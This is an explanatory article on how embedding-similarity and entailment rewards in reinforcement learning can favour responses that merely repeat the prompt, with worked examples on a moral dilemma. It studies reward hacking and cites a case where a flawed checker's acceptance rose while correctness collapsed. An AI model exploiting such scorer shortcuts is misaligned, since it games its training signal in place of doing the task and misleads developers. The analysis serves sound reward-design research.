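# Word overlap with the prompt as a shortcut in rewards built on sentence embeddings and entailment models

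## How embedding and entailment rewards are computed

Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model by sampling responses, scoring each one, and making the high-scoring responses more likely. For arithmetic or code, a program can check the answer and assign the score. Summaries, explanations and moral advice cannot be checked this way, so some developers score them with another, usually smaller, model. An embedding model measures how close a response is in meaning to a chosen text. An entailment classifier estimates whether one text follows from another. Both tend to give higher scores when the two texts share words, so a response can sometimes gain reward by repeating its prompt.

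The dilemma below follows the form of the short scenarios that *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) used to train a model on moral decisions.

> Your brother took cash from the shop where you both work. He says he will pay it back on Friday. Your manager has asked you who took the money. Do you tell her?

One possible response hands the question back:

> Your brother took cash from the shop where you both work, and you face a dilemma because your manager has asked you who took it.

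Another gives a reason and a decision:

If you stay silent, a blameless colleague remains under suspicion, and repayment on Friday would not undo that. I would let him confess tonight, and tell her myself if he refuses.

Each response is 25 words long. One is a prompt echo, meaning it repeats the prompt and adds almost nothing. The reasoned response need not be correct. Someone who thinks loyalty to a brother outweighs the risk to a colleague might disagree with it, but would have an argument to respond to.

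The *policy* is the language model being trained. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses. A separate model, the *scorer*, compares a response with some other text, the *target text*, and outputs a single number, the *reward*. The scorer usually stays frozen during training.

### Cosine similarity as a reward

A sentence embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a whole text. An embedding model learns to give texts of similar meaning vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

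$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. With $f$ for the embedding model, $y$ for the response and $t$ for the target text, the plain embedding reward is

$$R_{\text{emb}}(y,t)=\cos\big(f(y),f(t)\big).$$

Developers seldom use the raw number. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They paid nothing for a cosine $s$ at or below a threshold $\tau$, and stretched the rest back to the range from 0 to 1:

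$$R_{\text{sim}}=\begin{cases}0, & s\le\tau\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}, & s>\tau\end{cases}$$

They set $\tau$ to match the adequacy the model had reached after a short round of supervised training. If $\tau$ were 0.6, a cosine of 0.8 would give a reward of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9 would give 0.75, so a difference of 0.1 in cosine between two responses would become a difference of 0.25 in reward.

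Other systems also stretch the cosine. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for explaining answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. Cosines between any two explanations were high, so they took the original cosine, subtracted the response's cosine to an average embedding of the dataset, and multiplied the difference by four. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, Plashchinsky (2025) set negative cosines to zero and raised the rest to a power of at least one, which favours close matches. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) had already used a thresholded cosine to reward an agent when a caption of its action came close enough to a goal written by a language model.

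### The probability of entailment as a reward

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a *premise* entails a *hypothesis*, contradicts it, or does neither (*neutral*). As a premise, the shop dilemma entails "someone took money from the shop", contradicts "no cash is missing", and is neutral toward "your brother is in debt". A classifier returns a probability for each label.

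Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, turned that output into a reward for summaries. The source article $x$ is the premise and the summary $y$ is the hypothesis:

$$R_{\text{ent}}(y,x)=\log \Pr(\text{entailment}\mid x,y)$$

The classifier merges the neutral and contradiction labels into a single "not entailed" label. The reward is the natural logarithm of the entailment probability, and the policy receives all of it at the last token. The reward is about −2.3 at a probability of 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 0 at a probability of 1. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 0.59, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only about 0.10. The policy therefore gains most by removing statements that the classifier would reject.

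Many later systems score answers sentence by sentence. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) study a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by retrieved passages. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026), which uses its reward to guide a search over candidate answers, weights all three NLI probabilities and penalizes contradiction severely. It takes each sentence's best score over the retrieved snippets, so a sentence needs only one matching snippet to score well. Embedding and entailment rewards can also be combined. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) sums a cosine similarity, an entailment check in both directions and a count of matching named entities, then converts the total into pass or fail using a threshold that rises during training.

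### Why developers choose these scorers

The usual argument for embedding rewards is that they cost less to run than the main alternative, a large language model that reads and grades each of the many responses generated in training. Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, report that an embedding reward cut computing costs by up to 2.5 times against a 72-billion-parameter judge. On general commercial law, compared with the judge's reward, the embedding reward led all three models they trained to cover more of the reference answer but also to contradict the reference more often. One model contradicted it more often than before training. One would expect these results from a scorer that detects shared content better than it detects a misplaced "not".

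Entailment rewards can slow training. In *RSAT* (2026), which trains small models to reason over tables, reinforcement learning took 265 minutes for a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 16 minutes for the supervised stage before it. The paper attributes the difference to sampling eight candidates per question and running an NLI check on every reasoning step.

These scores can also take intermediate values. In Plashchinsky's five small tasks, a reward of 1 for an exactly correct output and 0 otherwise stayed near zero through 100,000 training episodes, because the GPT-2 models almost never produced the exact answer. The cosine reward gave partial credit to near misses, and the models improved. Neither reward required human labels, since a stronger model wrote the target texts. Roit and colleagues need no reference summaries, because their reward compares the summary only with the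 article.

Pappone and colleagues chose embeddings to avoid rewarding word overlap. They argue that ROUGE, a standard measure of shared word sequences, encourages a model to memorise key terms, whereas an embedding captures meaning. Language-model judges preferred the explanations from their embedding-trained policy to those from a ROUGE-trained one, which shows that an embedding improves on counting words. The comparison doesn't show how much of the cosine similarity still comes from shared words, and Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could game their reward in unforeseen ways.

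Embedding and entailment scorers seem suited to moral reasoning, since no program can verify a moral argument. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) write in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that the lack of a verifier had restricted earlier reinforcement learning to keyword heuristics and discrete rules. For example, An and Du's reward adds 0.3 for each word that the response uses from a moral framework's keyword list, up to 2.0, on top of a larger reward for choosing the action that the framework favours. They name "semantic-aware metrics" and learned evaluators as future work. Since the closest published moral reward explicitly scores vocabulary, the behaviour of an embedding reward on moral dilemmas must largely be inferred from other tasks.

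### Where the prompt's wording enters the score

Sharing words with the target text helps a response only if the policy can easily find those words. The prompt is the easiest source, and its wording can end up in the target text in four ways.

A developer who wants responses to stay on topic might use the prompt as the target text and reward the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the response and the prompt. A verbatim copy of the prompt has the same embedding, so it scores 1, the maximum. Plashchinsky used an exact copy of the prompt as the target in a task where copying was the goal, and average reward rose to between about 0.6 and 0.8 as the policy learned to copy. If the same formula were used to measure relevance in moral advice, a response that only repeated the prompt would get the maximum reward without giving any advice.

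**Reference answers often reuse the prompt's wording.** People who write model answers often restate the question first. A reference for the shop dilemma might begin "If your brother took cash from the shop where you both work", and a response that echoes the prompt would match that opening but miss everything after it. The overlap is greater in the Thai legal question-answering system, where the prompt contains both the question and retrieved sections of law. A sound reference answer has to draw on those sections, so much of its vocabulary is already in the prompt.

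**The principles share the prompt's vocabulary.** Suppose the target text is a workplace rule: "Never take money from the shop. If you know who took it, tell the manager." The echo contains "from the shop", "who took", "money" and "manager". The reasoned response comes close to applying the rule but shares only "if" and "tell" with it. This example is invented and no one has measured it, but principles specific enough to cover a dilemma will probably use some of the same nouns.

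In summarisation, the article is both the prompt and the premise of the entailment test. In question answering with retrieved passages, the passages likewise appear in both the prompt and the checker's input. Every text entails itself, so a copied sentence earns nearly full credit. Even a flawless classifier would accept the copy, and actual classifiers add to the problem by mistaking word overlap for entailment.

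With the dilemma as premise, even a perfect entailment scorer would rank the echo above the reasoned response. Almost everything in the echo follows from the dilemma, while reasoning about a case means saying things that the case description left out. For example, "Silence leaves a blameless colleague under suspicion" is a plausible new claim, so its correct label is neutral.

### From reward to training signal

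Most of the recent systems above train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them, and gives response $i$ the *advantage*

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the group's mean reward and $s_r$ the group's standard deviation. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) applies the same formula to open-ended text. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely, and every token in a response carries the same advantage. A KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from that of its starting model, restrains the change.

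The cosines in this table are invented, for a group of four responses to the shop dilemma.

| Response | Cosine | Advantage | Advantage with threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 0.82 | +1.34 | +1.57 |
| Partial echo with a weak reason | 0.78 | +0.45 | +0.17 |
| Reasoned response | 0.74 | −0.45 | −0.87 |
| Off-topic response | 0.70 | −1.34 | −0.87 |

Training on this group would make the reasoned response less likely only because it scored below the group's average, not because anything in the reward marks it as bad. The threshold makes this worse by reducing both the reasoned and the off-topic response to zero, so the reward no longer distinguishes them. A threshold of 0.6, below all four cosines, would not change any of the advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any uniform shift or rescaling.

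Any reward that all responses in a group receive equally also cancels. An and Du give +3 for an action that fits the chosen framework, −1 for one that does not, and −3 for an unclear decision. The echo would receive the −3 penalty. They argue that the keyword reward, capped at 2.0, cannot outweigh the decision reward. This holds when the responses' decisions differ, but if all four responses in a group choose the same action, the decision reward cancels and the keyword count alone determines the advantage.

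Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation when they compute the advantage. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called Dr.GRPO, in which the advantage is $r_i-\bar r$. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also leave out the division because, they argue, it biases updates towards prompts whose responses score nearly alike.

### Coverage and density

To tell whether a policy has begun to copy, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the scorer. Roit and colleagues use two from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi's 2018 work on news summaries. Scan the response from left to right and, at each position, take the longest run of words that also appears in the source. Call the resulting set of runs $F$, write $|f|$ for the number of words in a run and $|y|$ for the number in the response. Then

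$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|,\qquad \text{density}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{f\in F}|f|^2.$$

Coverage is the share of the response's words that lie in word sequences also found in the prompt. Density squares the length of each sequence, which gives long copied passages disproportionate weight.

If the shop prompt is the source and capitals and punctuation are ignored, the echo copies one run of 11 words ("your brother took … both work") and one of 9 ("your manager … the money"). Its coverage is 20/25 = 0.80 and its density is (121 + 81)/25 = 8.08. The reasoned response shares "on Friday", "he" and "tell her" with the prompt, so its coverage is 5/25 = 0.20 and its density is (4 + 1 + 4)/25 = 0.36.

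A summary can have high coverage but low density. Before any reinforcement learning, the largest summariser that Roit and colleagues trained on BBC articles had a coverage of 69% and a density of 0.79, which means it reused the article's words but hardly ever in sequence. Pham and colleagues use a stricter version of coverage, the *copy share*, which counts only words inside verbatim matches of some minimum length. With a minimum of three words, the echo still scores 0.80, while the reasoned response drops to zero.

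### Shortcuts and reward hacking

A *shortcut* is a surface feature that predicts the right label in a model's training data but not in general. One example is lexical overlap, the share of words that two texts have in common. Texts that mean the same thing often share words, so a scorer can learn to rely on overlap even where it predicts the wrong label.

*Reward hacking* concerns the policy. Li and colleagues restate a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues (2022). Let $J(\pi)$ be the average measured reward of policy $\pi$ and $J^*(\pi)$ its average true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

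$$J(\pi)<J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi)>J^*(\pi').$$

A reward is hackable if a worse policy can score higher than a better one. If a scorer gives echoing the prompt a higher score than reasoning, its reward is hackable, because a policy that always echoes will outscore one that always reasons. Hackability is a weak condition, however, because training may not find the worse policy.

Reward hacking in the ordinary sense occurs when measured reward rises during training while the quality it is meant to represent stays flat or falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a case under GRPO with a flawed answer-checker. The share of test responses that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Zhang and colleagues found a milder form with a cosine reward. Their embedding model was multilingual, so text that mixed Tibetan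 with Chinese could still score well, and the policy often produced such mixtures until the team added a rule that checked the script.

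## Why shared words raise embedding similarity

The link between shared words and cosine similarity is easiest to see in an embedding model much cruder than any that developers now use. Give each word in the vocabulary its own vector of length 1, at right angles to every other word's vector, and let a text's embedding be the average of its words' vectors. Word order and context play no part. Suppose text $a$ has $n$ distinct words, text $b$ has $m$, and they share $k$. Vectors at right angles have a dot product of zero, so only the shared words contribute:

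$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\frac{k}{nm},\qquad \lVert f(a)\rVert=\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\qquad \lVert f(b)\rVert=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}$$

Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

$$\cos\big(f(a),f(b)\big)=\frac{k}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

If the target text is a 20-word reference answer and 12 of its words also occur in the prompt, a response consisting of just those 12 words scores 12/√(20 × 12) = 0.77. A 20-word answer that shares eight words with the reference scores 8/20 = 0.40, however good its reasoning, and would need to share 16 to score higher than the copied words.

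Much of the echo's advantage comes from leaving out words that aren't in the reference. Each such word increases $m$ without increasing $k$, so explaining something in new words lowers the score. Even a fragment of four prompt words scores 4/√(20 × 4) = 0.45, more than the full answer.

A policy could also restate the prompt and then answer it. Suppose the eight words the answer shares with the reference are the eight that the prompt lacks. The echo and answer together have 32 words and share 20 with the reference, for a cosine of 20/√(20 × 32) = 0.79. Adding the echo to the answer raises the score by 0.39, while adding the answer to the echo raises it by about 0.02. Once a policy had learned to echo, this reward would do almost nothing to reinforce answering as well.

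Better word vectors narrow the gap because synonyms no longer have orthogonal vectors. If each of the answer's other 12 words is a synonym of one of the 12 reference words it lacks, and every such pair has cosine $s$, the answer scores $(8+12s)/20$. This exceeds the echo's 0.77 only if $s$ is above about 0.62, so even a word-for-word paraphrase of the reference could score below the echo. An answer that reached the same verdict by a different argument would share fewer synonyms with the reference and score lower.

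Real word vectors also tend to point in broadly the same direction. If every pair of different words has a cosine of 0.1 instead of 0, the echo's score rises to 0.91 and the original answer's to 0.81. The gap shrinks from 0.37 to 0.10, but the echo still scores higher. Because of how GRPO rescales rewards, the smaller gap does little to keep training from favoring the echo.

### What contextual encoders change

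Modern embedding models are transformers. They compute a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) using the text around it, and then either average these vectors or take the one at a single position, often the last. Because the vectors depend on context, a transformer can distinguish "the manager accused the brother" from "the brother accused the manager", which get the same embedding when fixed word vectors are averaged. Training on pairs of related texts also teaches the model to give paraphrases similar embeddings.

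Nothing in this design forces the model to discard the words themselves. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared activations in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Activations overlapped more when inputs shared a word form than when they shared a meaning. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with idioms. A model that understands "eager beaver" should place it near "hardworking person" and far from "impatient rodent", but the models tested still relied on the meanings of the component words. Both results concern words and short phrases, and an embedding of a whole text could in principle average such errors away.

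Similarity scores from early sentence embeddings tracked wording more closely than human ratings did. In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) compared cosine similarities from BERT, an early transformer encoder, with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into another. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. BERT's similarities correlated with edit distance at −0.50, while human similarity ratings of the same sentence pairs correlated with it at only −0.25. Their example was "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant", which differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

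The BERT-flow paper traced the overly strong link between BERT similarity and edit distance partly to word frequency. In BERT's vector space, common words lie close together near the origin and rare words are spread out farther away, so similarity partly reflects how common the words are. BERT-flow leaves BERT unchanged and learns an invertible transformation that spreads the embeddings evenly in all directions. This weakened the correlation between similarity and edit distance to −0.28, close to the figure for human ratings, and raised the correlation between similarity and human ratings from 0.59 to 0.74. These results are dated because they describe a model that had never been trained to compare sentences, whereas today's embedding models have been trained extensively to do so.

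Current embedding models still track word overlap. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 500 pairs of chatbot responses, each pair written to the same prompt. Cosine similarities from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a recent model, correlated at 0.63 to 0.65 with a set of measures that included two of word overlap, BLEU and a version of ROUGE. The cosSimilarities correlated at only 0.42 with people's judgements of shared meaning, which were collected for 90 pairs.

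This does not prove a bias. BLEU also correlated with the human judgements, at 0.54, so people too tend to judge responses that share words as similar in meaning. An embedding model that ignored overlap would therefore miss real evidence of similarity. The 90 pairs were also an unusual sample, because the team chose them to span a range of cosines and edited some to vary their form while preserving their content.

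Another of their results suggests that an embedding model does more than count words. Across 18 language models, responses from two different models to the same prompt had an average cosine of 0.82 but an average BLEU of only 0.06. Randomly paired responses, mostly to different prompts, had an average cosine of 0.11. The embedding model evidently detected shared content even when few word sequences matched, although BLEU would miss single words shared in a different order.

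The same figures suggest that little of the scale remains for judging quality. If any two responses to a prompt already have a cosine near 0.8, a modest bonus for copied words could decide which one ranks higher. In one pair that Qiu and colleagues highlight, the cosine was 0.85, but annotators gave the two responses 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form.

### Setting shared words against meaning

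Since overlap and meaning usually go together, a test of bias needs texts in which they come apart. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, ran such a test in June 2026. Each item has an *anchor* sentence, a *paraphrase* that preserves its meaning in other words, and a *distractor* that reuses the anchor's words but changes the meaning. The model passes if the anchor and the paraphrase lie closer to each other than either lies to the distractor:

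$$d(a,p)<\min\{d(a,d),\,d(p,d)\}$$

Here $d(\cdot,\cdot)$ is the distance between two embeddings after scaling them to length 1, so ranking by distance is equivalent to ranking by cosine.

The items came from two datasets. CounterFact consists of unfinished factual statements, and its distractors usually concern the same kind of fact about somebody else. SugarCrepe++ consists of image captions, and its distractors replace or swap an object, attribute or relation. The table applies the $k/\sqrt{nm}$ formula to one CounterFact example (the first row) and three SugarCrepe++ examples, ignoring capitalization and counting each distinct word once.

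| Anchor | Distractor | Paraphrase | Cosine with distractor | Cosine with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justin Fleming was originally from | Andrew Durante is originally from | Justin Fleming was native to | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| People standing near a table with open pizza boxes | "open" becomes "closed" | Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| A motorcycle is parked inside of a building | "inside" becomes "outside" | The building contains the parked motorcycle | 0.86 | 0.51 |
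| A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake | the two verbs change places | The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The word-averaging model gets the CounterFact example right because the person's name is a shared word. It gets the three caption examples wrong, and in the last one it gives the distractor and the anchor the same embedding. A contextual encoder has to overcome the similarity that shared words give the distractor by attending to a single word or to word order.

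Rizwan and colleagues tested two current embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, along with general-purpose language models from the Llama and Gemma families. Both embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the distractor changed the main object in the caption, and did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as colour or size, or a relation, such as who did what or where something stood. A model can pass many CounterFact items just by detecting that the names differ, so the near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look.

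An earlier benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, *VISLA Benchmark* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024), includes a hard item of this kind. The picture shows a white horse pulling a trolley behind it. One correct caption says that the horse pulls the trolley behind it, and another says that the trolley has the horse in front. The distractor says that the horse pulls a trolley in front of it. All 54 models tested, 20 text-only and 34 that also handle images, failed to pick out the two correct captions as the matching pair. One item is weak evidence of overall accuracy, and these models predate the current generation.

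Failures like these may occur because the shared words pull the anchor and distractor together, or because the embedding is too coarse to reflect a small change in meaning. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on coarseness by putting the anchor in a different language. A model is given, for example, a German sentence, its English translation and a near-copy of that translation with one change in meaning, and has to place the German sentence closer to the correct translation. Neither English sentence shares much wording with the German one, so word overlap gives neither an obvious advantage. Every embedding model tested still failed on a sizeable share of the items.

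Explicit negation was the easiest change for these models to detect. They had more trouble when the edit swapped two participants, replaced a word with its opposite or replaced a specific term with a general one. They also did worse on longer texts, with accuracy about 15% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, even though the edit still altered only one sentence. Part of the weakness on SugarCrepe++ therefore probably isn't caused by shared words, but it would affect a reward in a similar way. A reasoned response to a moral dilemma may run to several paragraphs, and if its embedding barely reflects who harmed whom in one sentence, shared vocabulary has more influence over the score.

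The layer-by-layer results in the June study also complicate the simplest explanation, that the failures come from traces of the original words. Rizwan and colleagues trained small linear classifiers to recover each input word from the model's internal vector at that position. Recovery was easy in the first layers and hardest about halfway through, where the models also preferred the distractor most often. If traces of the words were the whole problem, one would expect the most failures in the first layers, where recovery was easy. The researchers treat the classifiers as a diagnostic and do not claim to have found a causal mechanism.

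### Summaries built from the right words

Another experiment by Rizwan and colleagues is closer to how a reward works because it scores whole outputs. They took 500 news articles with human-written summaries and asked a language model to write a distractor for each article. The distractor had to reuse the article's distinctive words and names and match a set length, but convey nothing of what the article was about. Two automatic metrics then scored both the distractor and the human summary.

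The first metric, BERTScore, compares token vectors one by one instead of compressing each text into one vector. Each token is scored by the cosine of its best match in the other text. *Precision* $P$ is the average score of the response's tokens, *recall* $R$ is the average score of the other text's tokens, and BERTScore is $2PR/(P+R)$. With the right-angled word vectors from the start of this section, the 12-word echo has a precision of 1 and a recall of 12/20, so it scores 0.75. The 20-word answer scores 0.40. These scores are almost the same as before, so matching tokens individually does not by itself remove the reward for copying.

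BERTScore ranked the word-sharing distractor at or above the human summary for 64% of the articles. The distractors' average score was 0.691, compared with 0.649 for the human summaries. BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to one text given another, made the same mistake for 20%. It may do better because a language model often assigns a low probability to a jumble of borrowed words, whereas a high BERTScore requires only a good match for each token.

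The 64% figure may overstate the effect of shared words alone. A text that reuses an article's names and distinctive terms probably hints at its topic, so some distractors may have kept a little of the meaning. Each was still supposed to be useless as a summary, and a reward that preferred it to a human-written one would train a policy to write worse summaries.

### When repeating the question beats answering it

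Search engines use embeddings much as a reward does when the prompt is the target text. A *dense retriever* embeds a query and a large collection of documents, then returns the documents whose embeddings best match the query's.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents that differ in one respect and recorded which one a retriever scored higher. They turned annotated facts from Wikipedia passages into questions such as "When was Seyhun born?", with 250 questions for each test. In the literal matching test, both documents contained the answer, but one spelled the name as the question did and the other used a variant, such as "Houshang Seyhoun". Retrievers consistently scored the document with the exact spelling higher. In the repetition test, both documents again contained the answer, and retrievers gave the higher score to the one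 whose other sentences kept naming the subject.

The team reported these preferences as *t*-statistics, which divide the average difference in score by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. For literal matching, the statistics were 14.4 and 16.6 for two widely used retrievers, Contriever fine-tuned on search data and Dragon+. A large *t*-statistic means that a preference is consistent, not necessarily that it is large.

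One test combined several biases. In one example, the question was who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One document, the *foil*, gave the game's name twice and then said that it had received mixed reviews, but didn't name the publisher. The other document named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of unrelated text about a town in Nigeria. Across eight retrievers, the document with the answer scored higher than the foil in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model built for queries that require reasoning, did best.

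Those percentages do not measure the effect of shared words alone. The foil is also shorter and names its subject first, while eight irrelevant sentences dilute the answer. The separate tests found that retrievers favour short documents and early mentions. The team linked 33 of 60 ordinary retrieval errors to long documents, 11 to literal matching and 6 to repetition, so length seems to matter more than wording in everyday use. The combination is still worrying for reward design, because a response that only repeats the prompt is short, names everything the prompt names and contains nothing else.

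Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, make a cleaner comparison by adding only the query to an otherwise unchanged passage. They paired 50 real search queries with unrelated toxic statements and measured each statement's similarity to its query before and after appending the query to the statement. They also checked whether each passage would appear among the top ten results from a collection of 8.8 million. None did without the query. The table shows the average results for the five models that use cosine similarity.

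| Embedding model | Cosine, statement alone | Cosine, query appended | In top ten, query appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.685 | 0.881 | 59% |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 0.618 | 33% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 0.785 | 57% |
| MPNet | 0.001 | 0.601 | 33% |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 0.635 | 90% |

Across all the models, including four more that use the dot product, the passage reached the top ten for between 31% and 96% of queries. The word-averaging formula would predict such a jump. For example, a six-word query appended to a ten-word statement with no words in common would score 6/√(6 × 16) = 0.61. Repeating the query would raise the score further under that formula, but Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a single copy worked better than filling the available space with repeats, so the trained models do not simply add up matching words.

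An irrelevant statement reached the top ten by repeating the user's query. It outranked nearly all of the 8.8 million other passages, in a collection that includes passages annotators had marked as relevant to these queries. Adding the query could justify some increase in score, because a passage that contains a question is in some sense about that question and a human reader would also call it more relevant than before, but not a rank this high.

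In these experiments, researchers used fixed embedding models to score texts they had written, edited or assembled. They did not train a policy. The results show that such a scorer can rank repetition above an answer. Whether a policy would learn to exploit this also depends on how often it echoes the prompt to begin with, what else the reward measures and how strongly a KL penalty constrains it. The experiments also did not test any moral reasoning texts.

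### Why contrastive training leaves the bias in place

Embedding models learn mainly by *contrastive training*. Each training example is a pair of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. For a text $a$ and its partner $p$, the model has to pick out $p$ from a batch $B$ that also contains many unrelated texts, known as *negatives*. A standard form of the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

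$$L=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(a,p)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{x\in B}\exp\big(\cos(a,x)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant that controls how sharply the model must separate the partner from the rest. (It is unrelated to the reward threshold for which the previous section used the same letter.)

In most batches, a model can pick out the true partner by counting shared words. A passage that answers a question usually repeats some of its words, while a random passage about another subject repeats hardly any. Suppose a model gives the true partner a cosine of 0.6 and each of 1,023 unrelated texts a cosine of 0.05, with $\tau$ = 0.05. It then assigns the partner a probability of 98%, for a loss of 0.017. With a loss this small, training corrects very little, even if the model cannot tell a text about open pizza boxes from one about closed ones.

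Adding one distractor that reuses the words of $a$ with a different meaning and has a cosine of 0.9 lowers the partner's probability to about 0.25% and raises the loss to 6.0. That would put strong pressure on the model to learn the difference, but random batches seldom contain such near-copies unless developers add them as *hard negatives*.

This fits the pattern in the June study. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that a model trained with contrastive methods learns to rely on the easiest signal that separates the texts, often a name or a prominent object. Such a model would do well on CounterFact, where the names differ, and badly on captions that differ only in a colour or a preposition. They also suspect that part of the bias predates contrastive training. Developers build embedding models from language models trained to predict the next token, a task in which surface wording is a useful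 clue, and later training may mostly adjust the weight of existing features.

The choice of training pairs can strengthen the effect. The original Contriever learned without human labels, treating two segments of the same document as a related pair and other texts in the batch as negatives. Segments of one document tend to repeat the same names and terms, whether or not one answers a question about the other. In tests by Fayyaz and colleagues, this version of Contriever scored documents without the answer higher, on average, than documents with it, which they attribute to its training method. Models trained on real queries paired with relevant passages were better at recognising answers but still favoured literal matches.

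Ordinary benchmarks do little to expose this reliance on shared words, because a model can do well on them by matching broad topic and vocabulary. Choosing a larger model does not reliably fix the problem either. In the cross-language tests by Michail and colleagues, larger embedding models built on text-generating language models did no better than smaller encoders.

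## Why entailment classifiers reward repeated words

An entailment classifier can give a repetitive response a high score for two reasons. One is a *classifier error*, in which it outputs "entailment" because the words match. For example, every word in "You asked your manager who took the money" comes from the shop dilemma, but the sentence reverses who asked whom, so the dilemma doesn't entail it. Better training might correct this kind of error.

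The sentence "Your manager has asked you who took the money" is copied from the dilemma. The dilemma entails it, so a classifier that gives it the top score is correct. The developer's mistake was using entailment to measure the quality of advice, and improving the classifier won't fix that.

### What a perfect classifier would reward

Suppose the prompt $x$ is the premise, the response $y$ is the hypothesis, and the classifier is always right and always certain. Any response that follows from the prompt then has an entailment probability of 1, and the logarithmic reward that Roit and colleagues used gives it 0, the maximum. A verbatim copy, a shortened copy and a faithful paraphrase would therefore all earn the same reward, and any response that goes beyond the prompt would earn less.

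To see why, split the response into separate claims $c_1,\dots,c_n$. The prompt entails the whole response only if it entails every claim, so

$$\Pr(x\models y)\le\min_i \Pr(x\models c_i),$$

where $\models$ means "entails". An extra claim can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it.

This reward is close to what a developer wants for summaries, because a summary shouldn't add facts to its source, and the only thing missing is an incentive to be informative. But advice has to add claims that aren't in the prompt, so a response to the shop dilemma can earn the maximum reward only by leaving out both its decision and its reasons.

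In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) treated it as obvious that a sentence entails itself, and used this to screen participants in a test of human judgement. They included five pairs whose premise and hypothesis were the same sentence and five simple negations, and excluded anyone who got any of the ten wrong. This removed 105 of the 200 participants.

In practice the two problems add up. If a classifier assigns a slightly higher entailment probability to matching words than to a paraphrase, copying earns more reward than an honest restatement that would otherwise score the same.

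### Testing for overlap with HANS

Measuring how often word overlap misleads a classifier requires hypotheses that reuse the premise's words but do not follow from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a set of these called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three rules of thumb that usually give the right label but are not valid inferences.

| Heuristic | What it assumes a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
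|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of the premise's words | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap. The team wrote ten sentence templates for each of the three heuristics, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. A classifier that follows the heuristics labels all 30,000 examples "entailment" and gets half of them right.

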